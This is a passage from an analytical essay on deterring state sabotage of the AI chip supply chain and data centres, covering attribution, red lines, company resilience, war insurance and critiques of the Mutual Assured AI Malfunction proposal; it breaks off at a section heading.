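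Losing a few cables would be more of a nuisance than a disaster for Taiwan's chipmakers. Tong points out that they exchange data with foreign customers and suppliers to coordinate design, manufacturing and logistics, so a long outage could delay orders. A September 2026 report that Tong co-wrote for the USCC describes the cables between the United States and Taiwan as among the more vulnerable in the Pacific, and discusses how several simultaneous failures could use up the spare capacity. But a fab that already had its customers' designs could probably keep making chips for some time.

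### Finding the culprit and making it pay

Governments could raise *a* by investigating faster and announcing the results jointly. The United States and Britain took about eight months to publicly blame Russia for NotPetya, a cyberattack in June 2017 that cost companies billions of dollars. After a cyberattack disabled a satellite network serving Ukraine in February 2022, both countries and the European Union blamed Russia within eleven weeks. Even eleven weeks is a long time when customers' stocks of chips may last only a few months.

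Accepting weaker evidence would speed up attribution, but it could undermine assurance, a state's confidence that it won't be blamed if it doesn't attack. Suppose a lower standard of proof raised a would-be attacker's chance of exposure from 0.3 to 0.5, but also created a 0.2 chance that it would be blamed for an accident or another state's attack if it did nothing. Attacking would then raise its chance of being blamed by only 0.3, the same as before, so deterrence would be no stronger.

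In *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (2020), Sandeep Baliga, Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and Alexander Wolitzky model a situation in which several states might attack and the victim has only unreliable clues about which one did. If one state becomes more aggressive, the victim suspects it more and the others less, so the others become bolder too. Reducing false alarms strengthens deterrence, but insisting on near certainty can weaken it, because the victim then ignores clues that would have justified retaliation. The model suggests that if Russia were already sabotaging European infrastructure, China could reasonably hope that Russia would be blamed for an attack on ASML.

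Prosecution requires less international agreement than sanctions, but the suspects have to be within reach. Finnish authorities detained the crew of the cargo ship Fitburg on New Year's Eve. Ten months later, a court sentenced the captain to three and a half years in prison and the boatswain to two years and ten months, according to The Insider's *Finnish court sentences captain and boatswain of ship that damaged underwater cables* (2026). gCaptain's *Finnish Court Jails Cargo Ship Captain, Crew Member* (2026) reports that they were convicted of aggravated sabotage. Mok's *A Tale of Two Undersea Cables Sabotages* (2026) contrasts this with Hong Kong's decision two weeks later to drop its case, and concludes that affected countries should act themselves. Prison sentences probably deter ships' captains more than governments. That could still help, because a state that can't find willing crews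 would have to use its own ships, which are harder to disown.

The European Union has had a system for sanctioning foreign hackers since 2019 and has used it against Chinese and Russian hackers. Its members must agree unanimously to impose sanctions, and an asset freeze does little harm to a foreign government when the target is an army hacker with no assets in Europe.

A response does not have to take the same form as the attack. RUSI's *Beyond ‘Cyber’ in Deterrence* recommends that each government put one office in charge of assessing and choosing among all its tools, cyber and otherwise. If China sabotaged ASML, for example, the Dutch government could stop the company from servicing its machines in Chinese fabs. That would probably hurt China more than anything Dutch hackers could do, though ASML would also lose sales while it was recovering from the sabotage.

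### Have threats restrained hackers before?

The best-known apparent success of deterrence involved theft. In 2014 the United States charged five Chinese officers with hacking American companies, and the following year it prepared sanctions. In September 2015 Xi Jinping agreed with Barack Obama that neither government would steal trade secrets to help its companies. The security firm FireEye later found that intrusions by the Chinese groups it tracked had fallen by about 90% in two years. But the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement, and Xi was reorganising his armed forces at the time. By 2018, American officials were again complaining of widespread theft. The threat of sanctions, combined with a narrow demand that China could meet without giving up much, probably helped for a while.

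Even when the culprit is known, people may be less willing to punish a cyberattack. In *Escalation Firebreaks in the Cyber, Conventional, and Nuclear Domains* (2019), Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider asked Americans how their country should respond to attacks that did the same damage by different means. Support for military retaliation was considerably lower for cyberattacks. If governments feel the same way and *r* falls from 0.5 to 0.3, the value of the covert attack in the invented example rises from 31 to about 35.

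Since 2018 the United States has relied less on threats and more on continually disrupting hackers' operations. According to cyber persistence theory, which underlies this approach, states are always in contact online, so a defender gains more by constantly disrupting attackers than by threatening to retaliate. In August 2026 American authorities seized platforms that Chinese hackers had used to target NASA and the Federal Reserve, after similar operations in 2024 and 2025, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Highly Vulnerable to Cyber Threats From China*.

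Snyder (2026), in *Persistent Engagement and the Illusion of Cyber Equilibrium*, argues that disrupting attackers may burden them but is unlikely to bring long-term stability. Harknett (2026), in *A Rejoinder to Healey and Snyder*, defends persistent engagement, a theory he helped to develop. Volt Typhoon's history partly supports Snyder's argument. American authorities broke up its network of hijacked devices around the start of 2024, and by that November security researchers had found the group rebuilding it. Rebuilding still took time and effort, so the American operation may have been worthwhile as denial even though it did not deter the hackers.

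Ferren, Segal and Doshi argue in *The Cyber Gap* that the United States lacks the defences and credible deterrent to counter Chinese hacking. They recommend sharing more information about Chinese campaigns, imposing penalties for them, making networks more resilient and rebuilding the federal government's capacity. Joyce attributes the failure of American deterrence to inconsistent strategy, signalling and resolve rather than a lack of capability. If he is right, buying more cyberweapons would help less than responding consistently to attacks.

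### How precise should a red line be?

A government that announces exactly which acts it will punish makes its threat more believable, but it also shows attackers what they can get away with. In June 2021 Joe Biden gave Vladimir Putin a list of 16 kinds of infrastructure that hackers should leave alone. Critics objected that the list made everything else seem open to attack.

Suppose the attacker in the invented example splits its attack into ten parts, each a tenth of the size and small enough for the victim to ignore. It expects 60 − 20 = 40, which is better than the 31 from a single covert attack. But it also risks exposure ten times. If each part has an independent 30% chance of exposure, the victim has a 97% chance of catching the attacker at least once. If the victim has promised to punish the campaign as a whole, the expected punishment is about 29, and the value of attacking falls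 to 11. In practice the value would be somewhat higher, because catching a state once does not prove that it was behind the other nine incidents.

Since 2021, NATO members have declared that a series of cyberattacks could together amount to an armed attack, and that they would judge this case by case. This policy discourages an attacker from splitting its campaign into smaller attacks, but it does not set a threshold for how much damage is too much.

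If a government is vague about how much sabotage it will tolerate, a cautious attacker may stay well below the limit. But vagueness also lets the government do nothing without embarrassment, and attackers know this, so it probably works best for governments that have punished earlier attacks. A government without such a record might do better to state precisely what harm it will not tolerate, such as a week's stoppage at a fab, and stay vague about the punishment. It could add that the harm from smaller acts counts towards that limit.

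American policy in 2026 is vague about both. The White House's *President Trump’s Cyber Strategy for America* (2026), published in March, promises to "create real risk for adversaries" and to impose consequences on those who act against the United States, but does not specify which acts would bring which consequences. The strategy's six pillars mirror earlier government policies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration’s Cyber Strategy* (2026).

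Bloomberg Government's *Trump Cyber Strategy Zeroes in on Offensive Cyber, AI Race* (2026) reports that the strategy also offers companies incentives to identify and disrupt adversaries' networks. In September, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross defended letting businesses help the government deter cybercrime (Geller, *National cyber director defends private-sector hacking program, urges focus on security basics*, 2026). If private firms disrupt foreign hackers, a foreign government may find it harder to tell whether Washington is sending it a warning.

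### A deterrence strategy for American AI

Gekker and colleagues propose a national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging American AI systems and infrastructure. A detailed and largely classified policy would guide government departments in choosing a response, such as sanctions or diplomatic penalties. The government would also publish a shorter, deliberately less specific statement telling adversaries that attacks have consequences. Independent researchers could begin by working out which responses would be proportionate to which acts and what existing law allows. Senior officials would have to take on the main task of getting several departments to agree on a policy, which no office is currently responsible for.

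The classified part should make the public part more credible, because officials who have already agreed on a response can act quickly after an attack. Gekker and colleagues also warn that naming certain AI assets as strategic could draw attention to their value and vulnerability. That risk seems small for the largest sites, whose importance is already well known, but greater for an obscure supplier.

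The deterrence proposal came first among 68 projects that experts rated for importance at a workshop with 14 participants. They scored each project from 1 to 5, and Gekker and colleagues converted the scores to −10, 0, 1, 10 or 100 before averaging them. The proposal averaged 46.89, just ahead of sharing intelligence with AI companies at 46.75. An average of 46.89 is possible only if nine experts scored the proposal and four of them gave it a 5. If one of those four had given it a 4, its average would have fallen to 36.89 and it would have ranked seventh. The experts also disagreed about it more than about most projects.

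The strategy did much worse on cost-effectiveness, scoring 0.18, while a public collection of security advice came first with 2.29. Gekker and colleagues calculated cost-effectiveness by dividing importance by the effort required and by the number of existing efforts plus one. The collection averaged only 8.75 for importance, so its high score reflects how easy it would be to produce.

The strategy would protect American assets, but many of the chokepoints are abroad. ASML is in the Netherlands, a NATO member that could at least ask for help under the alliance's policy on cyberattacks. Taiwan has no such treaty, and a promise to treat sabotage of its fabs as an attack on the United States would reopen the question of whether the United States would fight for Taiwan. A promise to sanction any state that sabotages a major supplier of American AI chips could cover TSMC without answering that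 question.

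## What can companies do to deter attacks?

Companies own most of the AI chip supply chain, but they have fewer ways to deter an attack than governments do. A company can't lawfully bomb an attacker, and in most countries it can't break into an attacker's computers without official permission. It rarely controls the air defences around its buildings. Most of what it can do is deterrence by denial.

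### Why a company may spend too little

Suppose a data centre faces a 10% chance of a successful attack during its lifetime. The attack would cost $1 billion. The owner would lose $300 million, and others, such as customers who could not make payments or run their businesses, would lose $700 million. Protection would cost $40 million and cut the chance to 4%. It would prevent an expected loss of $60 million, so it is worthwhile for society. But it would save the owner only $18 million, so the owner would not buy it.

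The choice of site has the same problem. Suppose building in a more dangerous country with cheap power saved the owner $50 million but raised the risk of an attack by ten percentage points. The owner would expect to lose another $30 million and still gain $20 million overall, while everyone else would expect to lose $70 million. Where a host government provides much of the capital, as Gulf states often do, the owner has even less to lose.

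Customers could correct some of this by choosing safer providers. After the 2026 strikes, the Council on Foreign Relations noted that customers might press cloud companies for assurances that such disruptions won't recur, which no company with sites in the Gulf can reasonably give.

### Copies and spare capacity

The cheapest form of denial is to keep copies of data in places that an attacker is unlikely to strike at the same time. Amazon's AWS divides its cloud into regions, and each region into availability zones. Each zone is a group of data centres, and the zones are far enough apart that one fire or flood should not stop two of them. Iran's strikes damaged several zones in Bahrain, more than AWS had designed its services there to withstand (InfoQ, *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones*, 2026). Keeping copies in two Bahraini zones prepared customers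 for an accident, but not for an attack on several zones. AWS said in a notice that most customers have restarted in other regions (quoted in Haranas, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, 2026).

After Ukraine's third strike, Yandex told customers to consider recovery plans that did not rely solely on its other sites, Antoniuk reported. Customers who had switched on automated backups lost no data, according to The Moscow Times' *Nearly 3% of Cloud Customer Data Permanently Lost After Drone Strikes* (2026).

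Designers of backup systems for accidents usually assume that sites fail independently. If each of three sites has a 1% chance of failing in a given month, all three will fail in the same month about once in a million months. But an attacker can hit all three in one week, as Ukraine did.

Spare processing power is much harder to arrange than spare copies of data. Yandex reached agreements with three competitors, Selectel, K2Cloud and VK Cloud, to help affected customers move. But Yandex Cloud had about 64,000 customers, Russia's data centres were nearly full, and Ukraine hit a VK site within days. Some Russian companies have since moved services abroad or started keeping backups there, and demand has risen most noticeably for sites in Kazakhstan, according to The Kyiv Independent.

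AI companies would have the most trouble keeping spare computing capacity. They can back up a model on a few drives, but they can't afford to leave scarce AI chips idle. They could instead plan to pause training after an attack and use the training chips to serve the damaged site's customers. This plan would cost little unless an attack occurred.

Backups deter an attacker only if the attacker knows about them. A company can therefore publish the results of its recovery tests without revealing where the backup sites are. The evidence from Ukraine is discouraging, though. Datagroup's backup sites kept its services running in September, but Russia struck the company again in October. Russia may have wanted to destroy expensive equipment, or hoped the backups would eventually run out.

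### Withholding service and sharing evidence

A supplier can threaten to stop servicing an attacker's machines or sending spare parts. This is deterrence by punishment, and unlike remotely disabling machines in Taiwan, it could affect fabs in the attacker's own country. But ASML would lose sales if it carried out the threat, and its Chinese customers could sue it for breach of contract. The threat is more credible if a government has promised to order the cut-off, or if the contracts already allow the supplier to suspend service after an attack.

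A company's threat to withhold its services would not have deterred the attackers of 2026, because American sanctions already kept Iran from buying Amazon's services and Ukraine had blocked Yandex in 2017.

Companies can also share evidence of intrusions. In May 2023, Microsoft published its findings on Volt Typhoon on the same day that government agencies issued their warning about the group. Such reports support deterrence by denial because they help other companies remove the intruders. They also make it easier to identify the attackers, which helps governments punish them.

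Companies hesitate to share information because disclosure can worry customers, invite lawsuits and anger a government that controls a large market. Research by the Atlantic Council (2025), an American think tank, found that moral clarity and existing business interests led companies to help Ukraine, while the risk of Russian retaliation was one of the factors that discouraged them.

### Bargaining for air defence

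Companies that can't shoot down drones themselves can ask their host governments to do so. After the strikes on Amazon, Chris McGuire, a former White House technology official, suggested that data centres in the Middle East might need missile defence (Kahn, 2026, *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*). In Ukraine, designating cloud systems as critical infrastructure gives them priority for air defence and power, and access to international reconstruction money, according to the Atlantic Council (2026).

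A company has the most bargaining power with a host government before it builds, since it can still go elsewhere. But even a firm promise to defend the site may not hold in a long war, when a government with too few interceptors has to choose between protecting a data centre and protecting a power station.

### Insurance and liability

Ordinary commercial policies exclude war, so owners have to buy separate cover. Before the Iran war, $100 million of war and terrorism cover in the Gulf cost $250,000 a year. By early April 2026 it cost $5 million, Joe Peiser of the insurance broker Aon said in Hoffman (2026), *The cost of ‘war insurance’ in the Gulf has risen 1,900%*. The most cover a developer could buy for a single data centre fell from $3 billion to about $100 million, about 0.3% of the cost of the $30 billion Stargate UAE project.

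Higher premiums should push new projects towards safer places, because the owner now pays for more of the risk. They have less effect on existing sites. Peiser estimated that insurers had $50 billion of war policies in the Middle East at the old, lower prices, and noted that a data centre, unlike a tanker, can't be moved. Cover is also limited for other kinds of damage. *Data center values outstrip insurance capacity as AI build-out accelerates* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that up to half the value of a very large campus may be uninsured.

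War exclusions can also discourage a victim of covert sabotage from helping to identify the attacker, because its insurer may not pay if the attacker was a state. After the NotPetya cyberattack, insurers refused to pay the drug company Merck about $1.4 billion, arguing that Russia's attack was an act of war. A New Jersey appeals court rejected the argument in 2023, but many insurers have since written clearer exclusions for cyberattacks by states.

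Companies can also shift losses to their customers. Two days after Ukraine's first strike, Yandex changed its terms to exclude liability for failures caused by drone attacks. It said it was only making terms consistent across its services, according to Kommersant's *«Яндекс» добавил атаки БПЛА в список форс-мажоров* (2026). In July, its online marketplace had exempted itself from liability for similar losses, as The Moscow Times reported in *Yandex Market Limits Liability for Drone Attacks After Wildberries Strikes* (2026).

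Yandex's cloud business declared that events beyond its control (force majeure) excused it from its obligations from 8 October to 18 November, according to Kommersant's *«Яндекс» заявил о возвращении к привычному режиму работы облаков* (2026). It also waived fees for cloud services and office software until the end of October, according to The Moscow Times' *Yandex Waives Cloud and Software Fees After Ukrainian Drone Attacks* (2026).

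These exemptions may not hold up in court. In *Russian Companies Want To Avoid Liability for War-Related Damages*, Darbinyan (2026) doubts that Russian companies can escape liability this way. A judge might well question whether a drone strike still counts as extraordinary in the fifth year of a war.

Liability can make protection worthwhile for the owner. If the owner in the invented example had to compensate customers for another $400 million of their losses, protection would save the owner $42 million, slightly more than its $40 million cost. But customers can prevent some losses more cheaply themselves, as those who backed up their Yandex data did. A reasonable rule would leave customers responsible for copying their data, provided the company offers backups and warns of the danger, and hold the company responsible for where and how it builds.

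### Does military work make a data centre a target?

American forces run some of their work on AWS. According to Kahn, several news organisations reported that the forces also used Anthropic's AI model Claude, which runs on AWS, to assess intelligence and identify targets during the strikes on Iran. Nobody has shown that any of this work ran in the Gulf. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) nevertheless blames Washington for giving the region's data centres both a civilian and a military role.

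Under the laws of war, a civilian building can become a lawful target if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. A company with military customers therefore gives an attacker a better excuse to strike its buildings. Cloud companies move work between buildings, so outsiders can't tell which servers hold military data, and the owner can't easily prove that a particular building holds none.

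But American ownership or economic value alone seems to have been enough for attackers to choose or threaten some sites. Iran's threat of 31 March covered 18 American companies, including the bank JPMorgan. Ukraine hit a Sberbank data centre that was still under construction, so it could hardly have been serving the Russian army.

Military work probably makes a data centre more likely to be attacked, though refusing it would probably not have prevented the attacks on Amazon's sites in March. Companies could put military work in separate buildings guarded by the armed forces and say so publicly. That would weaken an attacker's excuse and might make allies more willing to condemn an attack. Separating the work would also make recovery simpler. A large cloud company can usually shift work to another region, but the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, warns that companies lose this advantage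 where governments have integrated classified military systems.

### Should companies build frontier data centres abroad?

Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) argues that companies' ordinary commercial decisions about where to build don't account for national security risks. Foreign spies might steal or sabotage a model, local law might force a company to hand over data, and a host government could use its control of the site as leverage in a dispute. Underground construction, jamming and air defences are expensive and may not stop a long campaign of attacks by cheap drones. No agreement with the host can guarantee a site's physical safety.

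Brookings wants the United States to decide which kinds of work can go to which countries, and on what conditions, but it does not oppose building abroad. Its paper, supported by Google's charitable arm, is the first of a series and does not yet estimate how likely an attack is.

The best counterargument is that the United States may not be able to build enough at home. Brookings itself acknowledges that connecting a site to the grid can take years and that some states and counties are trying to halt new data centres. *The Answer to America's Data Center Problem* (Duncan, Constant and colleagues, 2026) presents global partnerships as the solution. Before the strikes, the think tank CNAS (2025) recommended that Washington keep working with the Emirates and Saudi Arabia on secure data centres, with safeguards to protect America's lead in compute. Both countries are still competing for the computing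 work that Silicon Valley is considering moving offshore, according to AGSI's *The U.S. Data Center Struggle and the Gulf Offer*.

A rough calculation shows why companies find building abroad attractive. Suppose a foreign campus could open two years before an American one but had a 3% chance each year of being destroyed. The company would gain two years of computing in exchange for about a 6% chance of losing the campus during that time. If demand for AI keeps growing, many companies would accept that risk even if they had to bear the whole loss.

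This is a strong argument for building abroad, but a weaker one for building within range of Iran. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) argues that democracies should build AI infrastructure together. This would add capacity in safer places, though power there may cost more than in the Gulf.

It also makes sense for companies to spread the services that answer users' questions across many places and keep the largest training sites in the safest countries. Brookings notes that these services benefit from being close to users, while training can happen almost anywhere. The services are also easier to move after an attack. Unfortunately, cheap power and capital make the Gulf especially attractive for training.

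### Should governments require protection, pay for it or insure it?

Russia now requires such protection. A decree of August 2026 lets the government temporarily take over critical infrastructure whose operators fail to protect it, according to The Record's *Russian data centers face new security requirements amid Ukraine's drone threats*. The head of one Russian hosting company expects higher costs for users. According to a leaked document from the oil company Rosneft, many of the available defences, such as nets and metal barriers, could not guarantee safety. If protection in the invented example cut the risk only from 10% to 8%, it would cost $40 million and prevent $20 million of expected losses, so requiring it would waste money.

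Rules are most useful for cheap measures that clearly work, such as keeping copies in another region and testing recovery. Lawfare suggests baseline standards in the United States for building access, staff screening and hardware vetting, but notes that American regulators lack jurisdiction overseas. The US government could get round this by making security a condition of export licences for AI chips.

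Government grants to companies can also work. In the original example, a grant of slightly more than $22 million would persuade the owner to buy protection that prevents $60 million of losses. But the government would have to guess how much the owner needed, and the owner would have good reason to exaggerate. Governments should probably pay for air defence themselves, since they control it and it protects the neighbours too.

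Public insurance has a recent precedent. When private insurers withdrew from the Strait of Hormuz, an American government agency announced up to $40 billion of reinsurance for shipping, while JPMorgan analysts estimated the missing cover at about $352 billion (World Economic Forum, *How war in the Middle East is turning governments into insurers*, 2026). Three large American insurers, Chubb, AIG and Berkshire Hathaway, backed the scheme (Recamara, *War-risk insurance braces for prolonged elevated premiums as Hormuz ceasefire buckles*, 2026).

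The World Economic Forum article warns that public backing distorts the price of risk. This could be a serious problem for data centres. If the government covered all of an owner's losses free of charge, the owner would save nothing by protecting a site and would have reason to choose the cheapest one, however dangerous it was. A public insurer should therefore charge more for exposed sites and make the owner pay the first part of any loss. It could also refuse to cover companies that keep no copies outside the region.

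## Would threats to sabotage rival AI projects make chip supply safer?

Governments and companies would use the threats examined so far to prevent attacks on the AI chip supply chain. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, proposes a different kind of threat, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). A state would threaten to attack part of the chain, usually a data centre, to stop a rival from building AI powerful enough to dominate everyone else. If MAIM worked, states would have less to fear from each other's AI projects, and so less reason to attack the fabs that supply them. But MAIM can only work while data centres remain easy to attack.

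### The proposal

Hendrycks and colleagues define superintelligence as AI that is vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They worry most about reaching it through an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human help and each generation designs a better one. A country that began a recursion a few months ahead of its rivals could finish far ahead, perhaps with weapons that could disable their nuclear forces. It could also lose control of the AI, which would endanger everyone. Either prospect would give rivals a reason to stop the project early.

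States could escalate in steps to stop a rival's AI project. They would begin by spying on it. They could then sabotage it covertly, for example by corrupting the training of a model or interfering with the fabs that make the project's chips. Open cyberattacks come next, and physical strikes on data centres are a last resort. Beyond that, a state could threaten things unrelated to AI. MAIM is mostly deterrence by denial, because a government that expects sabotage should expect its project to fail.

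Hendrycks and colleagues think states would behave roughly like this anyway, and they want to make that behaviour more predictable. Under their proposal, governments would tell each other which projects they would attack and how they would escalate. They would build large data centres far from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people, and allow inspections to distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary ones. They would also avoid making their own AI projects too hard to attack. The precedent is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that each stayed exposed to the other's missiles.

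### Can a country protect its chips and leave its AI exposed?

Backup sites, air defences and underground buildings weaken MAIM by making data centres harder to disable. American policy could also conflict with MAIM if the United States adopted the deterrence strategy that Gekker and colleagues recommend, which would commit it to specific responses to any attack on its AI infrastructure. Under MAIM, Washington would have to accept that China might justifiably carry out such an attack.

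In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney describe the opposite policy as a real option. The United States could promise massive retaliation for any sabotage, harden its data centres and hide how far its AI had advanced. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear red lines. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also want AI infrastructure that can survive an attack, because they think resilience would do more to prevent a war.

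*Superintelligence Strategy* itself recommends protecting one part of the supply chain by making more AI chips in the United States, since an invasion of Taiwan could cut off the supply. A country could in principle have well-protected fabs and vulnerable training sites. The fabs would keep the economy supplied, and rivals could still stop a bid for dominance by sabotaging the training sites.

In practice this would be hard to arrange, because the chips that answer users' questions can also train new models. If a government protected its ordinary cloud data centres and left only the largest training site exposed, it could move the training to the protected data centres after an attack. Rivals would therefore have reason to object to protecting any large group of AI chips.

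Leaving a data centre vulnerable to rival governments also leaves it vulnerable to everyone else. During the Cold War, only a few countries had missiles that could exploit the lack of defences, but in 2026 Iran and Ukraine disabled data centres with drones. An American campus in the Gulf that was vulnerable enough to reassure China would also be vulnerable to Iran. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes a similar problem with computer security, which would have to be strong enough to stop terrorists from stealing a model yet weak enough for other governments to watch the project and interfere with it.

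### What would replace the second strike?

MAIM takes its name from mutual assured destruction, the condition in which the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other. Many of their weapons were on submarines, which could survive a surprise attack and then retaliate against the attacker's cities. The threat of this retaliation, called a second strike, left neither side with much to gain by attacking first. Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that MAIM inverts this logic, because Cold War stability came from the futility of a first strike and MAIM makes first strikes part of the system.

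*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) expresses the difference in a formal model. In a nuclear standoff, a first strike is worthwhile only if the prize is greater than

(*I* + (1 − π)*D*) / π.

Here π is the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's weapons before they can be used, *D* is the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and *I* is what the attacker loses by trying. Suppose *I* is 10 and *D* is 1,000. If the strike has a 90% chance of success, a prize worth about 122 justifies it. If the enemy's submarines cut that chance to 10%, the prize would have to be worth 9,100. Each side can therefore hold off on striking.

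In the model, a country that falls behind in a race to build AI as capable as people has no equivalent protection. The winner dominates the loser completely, so the loser can't retaliate, and if the winner loses control of its AI, the loser suffers too. Waiting is therefore dangerous whether or not the winner keeps control of its AI. This conclusion depends heavily on the model's assumption of complete domination.

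The ability to retaliate with sabotage could partly serve as a second strike. China's missiles and hackers do not depend on its largest AI data centres, so if the United States disabled those, China could still disable America's. Each side would have some reason not to attack first. But a rival with superintelligence might be able to block retaliation. Mazarr points out that a country which finished before anyone attacked could then prevent the attack. The pressure to strike would grow as a project neared completion.

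Nuclear weapons are the other candidate. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) notes that to gain a decisive advantage, a country would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation below a disastrous level, which would require meeting several demanding technical conditions. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports a disagreement about whether AI could achieve this. Some analysts worry that it could find hidden submarines or build a missile defence that lets nothing through. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat even a superintelligence's efforts to do so.

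If Fearon is right, China could deter an American superintelligence with the weapons it already has, and would have much less need to attack data centres. If he is wrong, China would urgently need to attack them, and would have no secure second strike to make waiting safe. MAIM is therefore likely to be least stable when China's second strike is not secure, which is the situation it was designed for.

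Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that critics apply the wrong standard. They argue that MAIM depends on pre-emption, like American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, so it doesn't need retaliation. It doesn't need attribution either, since sabotage can stop a project even if nobody knows who did it. They add that mutual assured destruction has lasted even though its assumptions were often strained.

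This is a good answer to the objection that sabotage must resemble nuclear retaliation to be useful, but it does not show that pre-emption would be stable. Iran had no nuclear weapons, so attacking its programme was much safer than attacking a Chinese or American one would be. Even so, the United States and Israel were at war with Iran five months after Hendrycks and Khoja used the example, and Iran was soon hitting data centres in the Gulf.

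### Could a rival see the danger in time?

Satellites can see a large data centre, but not what its chips are computing. Wildeford and Delaney warn that developers could also hide smaller sites or spread training among them. Even with full access to a model, a rival might struggle to judge how dangerous it was. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025) notes that even developers can't reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and that later improvements can make a finished model much more capable.

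Jason Ross Arnold gives the example of the Chinese company DeepSeek in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025). In January 2025, DeepSeek released a model that had needed far less computing power than its American rivals, which surprised officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations. An intelligence service counting chips would have underestimated DeepSeek. Such a service could also make the opposite mistake and interpret chips stockpiled for a national cloud service as evidence of a bid for dominance.

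False alarms could easily outnumber real ones. Suppose one in 50 of the large projects that a government watches is a bid for dominance, and its spies flag 90% of the real bids but also 10% of the ordinary projects. A flagged project has only about a 16% chance of being a real bid. That chance might justify more spying, but it would hardly justify a missile strike.

Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that a government could obtain them by threatening sabotage. MIRI objects that this is circular, because the threat is credible only if the government can tell when a rival has crossed the line, which requires inspections. The government could avoid this problem by threatening something else, such as ordinary data centres, but that would be a kind of blackmail that states have reason to resist.

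Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They are right that China and the United States would spy on each other's projects anyway, but a declared policy of attacking advanced projects gives every developer an extra reason to hide one. It also makes spying look more threatening, since the same access could help a rival monitor a project, steal it or sabotage it. The critics' argument is stronger unless governments agree on inspections before anyone makes a threat.

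### Where is the red line?

MIRI lists seven conditions for successful deterrence, and the first three concern the red line. It must be impossible to do the forbidden activity without crossing the line, other states must be able to see when someone crosses it, and everyone must know where it is. Hendrycks proposed a large fleet of AI systems doing fully automated AI research as an example of a red line.

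But developers can approach this line in small steps. AI can write a tenth of the code, then half, then nearly all of it, and later choose the experiments as well. Rendall and colleagues think this process is arguably already in its early stages, because AI coding agents have become crucial to AI engineering. No government has publicly said which further step it would answer with sabotage.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a red line needn't be exact. American generals have suggested, without specifying a threshold, that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on the country's infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. No cyberattack has taken down the American power grid. Many laws also use vague words such as "reasonable" and still influence behaviour. Governments could start with a vague warning and make it clearer through regular talks.

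Vagueness is less of a problem for threats meant to deter cyberattacks on a power grid, because hackers know when they are causing a blackout. But an AI company that automates a little more of its research each month may believe it has done nothing unusual. The talks would be worth having, but until they produced a clearer threshold, a government would have to guess which of its companies' projects might provoke an attack.

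Timing makes the guess more dangerous. MIRI thinks a recursion could move too fast for a rival to notice and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years, which would leave time to act. Nobody has observed a full recursion, so neither estimate deserves much confidence. A government that feared a fast recursion would want to attack before one began, and its rival would know this. Arnold describes how each side could then strike just because it expected the other to.

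### How much would sabotage achieve?

MIRI doubts that sabotage could do more than delay a project. Developers save copies of a model as they train it, so they could resume from one after an attack. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In two tabletop exercises about superintelligence, players representing the United States and China often sabotaged each other covertly, which slowed both sides somewhat but stopped neither. Such games are weak evidence about real governments, but they show that constant sabotage need not stop a project.

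Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, asks what a delay of a few months would achieve. That depends on the size of the lead. In 2025 Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind the United States, so a six-month delay to the leading American project could have let China catch up. A commenter defending MAIM beneath their essay argues that stealing a rival's model also narrows the gap, without destroying anything.

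However, a saboteur might have to delay a rival project many times. Barnett and Scher warn that each side could run out of sabotage methods as its rival fixed weaknesses. Mowshowitz expects human saboteurs to become less useful as AI does more of the work and checks it for errors.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, identify a more basic weakness. A country that stops its project to avoid sabotage loses the project, just as it would if the sabotage succeeded. Suppose superintelligence would be worth 1,000 to a government, finishing the project would cost another 20, and rivals had a 95% chance of stopping it. Continuing would still be worth 0.05 × 1,000 − 20 = 30. To deter the government, rivals would have to add a punishment of more than 30 or make failure almost certain. MIRI draws the same conclusion, that MAIM would probably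 have to rely on wider and more dangerous threats.

Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined country. It could make that country spend money on protection instead of research, or choose a less alarming method than full recursion. If the country ignored milder attacks and kept hardening its project, its rivals would learn that it was determined to dominate them. The first two effects seem plausible. The third is less convincing, because a government might harden its data centres simply because someone keeps attacking them.

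The two sides also disagree about how easily developers could protect AI projects from attack. Hendrycks and Khoja say the largest data centres are too big and produce too much heat to put underground easily. Mazarr answers that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. The attacks of 2026 partly support both arguments. Ukraine's strikes on Yandex suggest that a few large sites are hard to defend, but most of Yandex's services recovered within weeks, and the Emirates responded to Iran's attacks by planning to scatter their AI campus. Attackers can probably reach concentrated AI projects today, but each attack would encourage developers to spread out their next projects.

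### Would anyone dare, and would it stop there?

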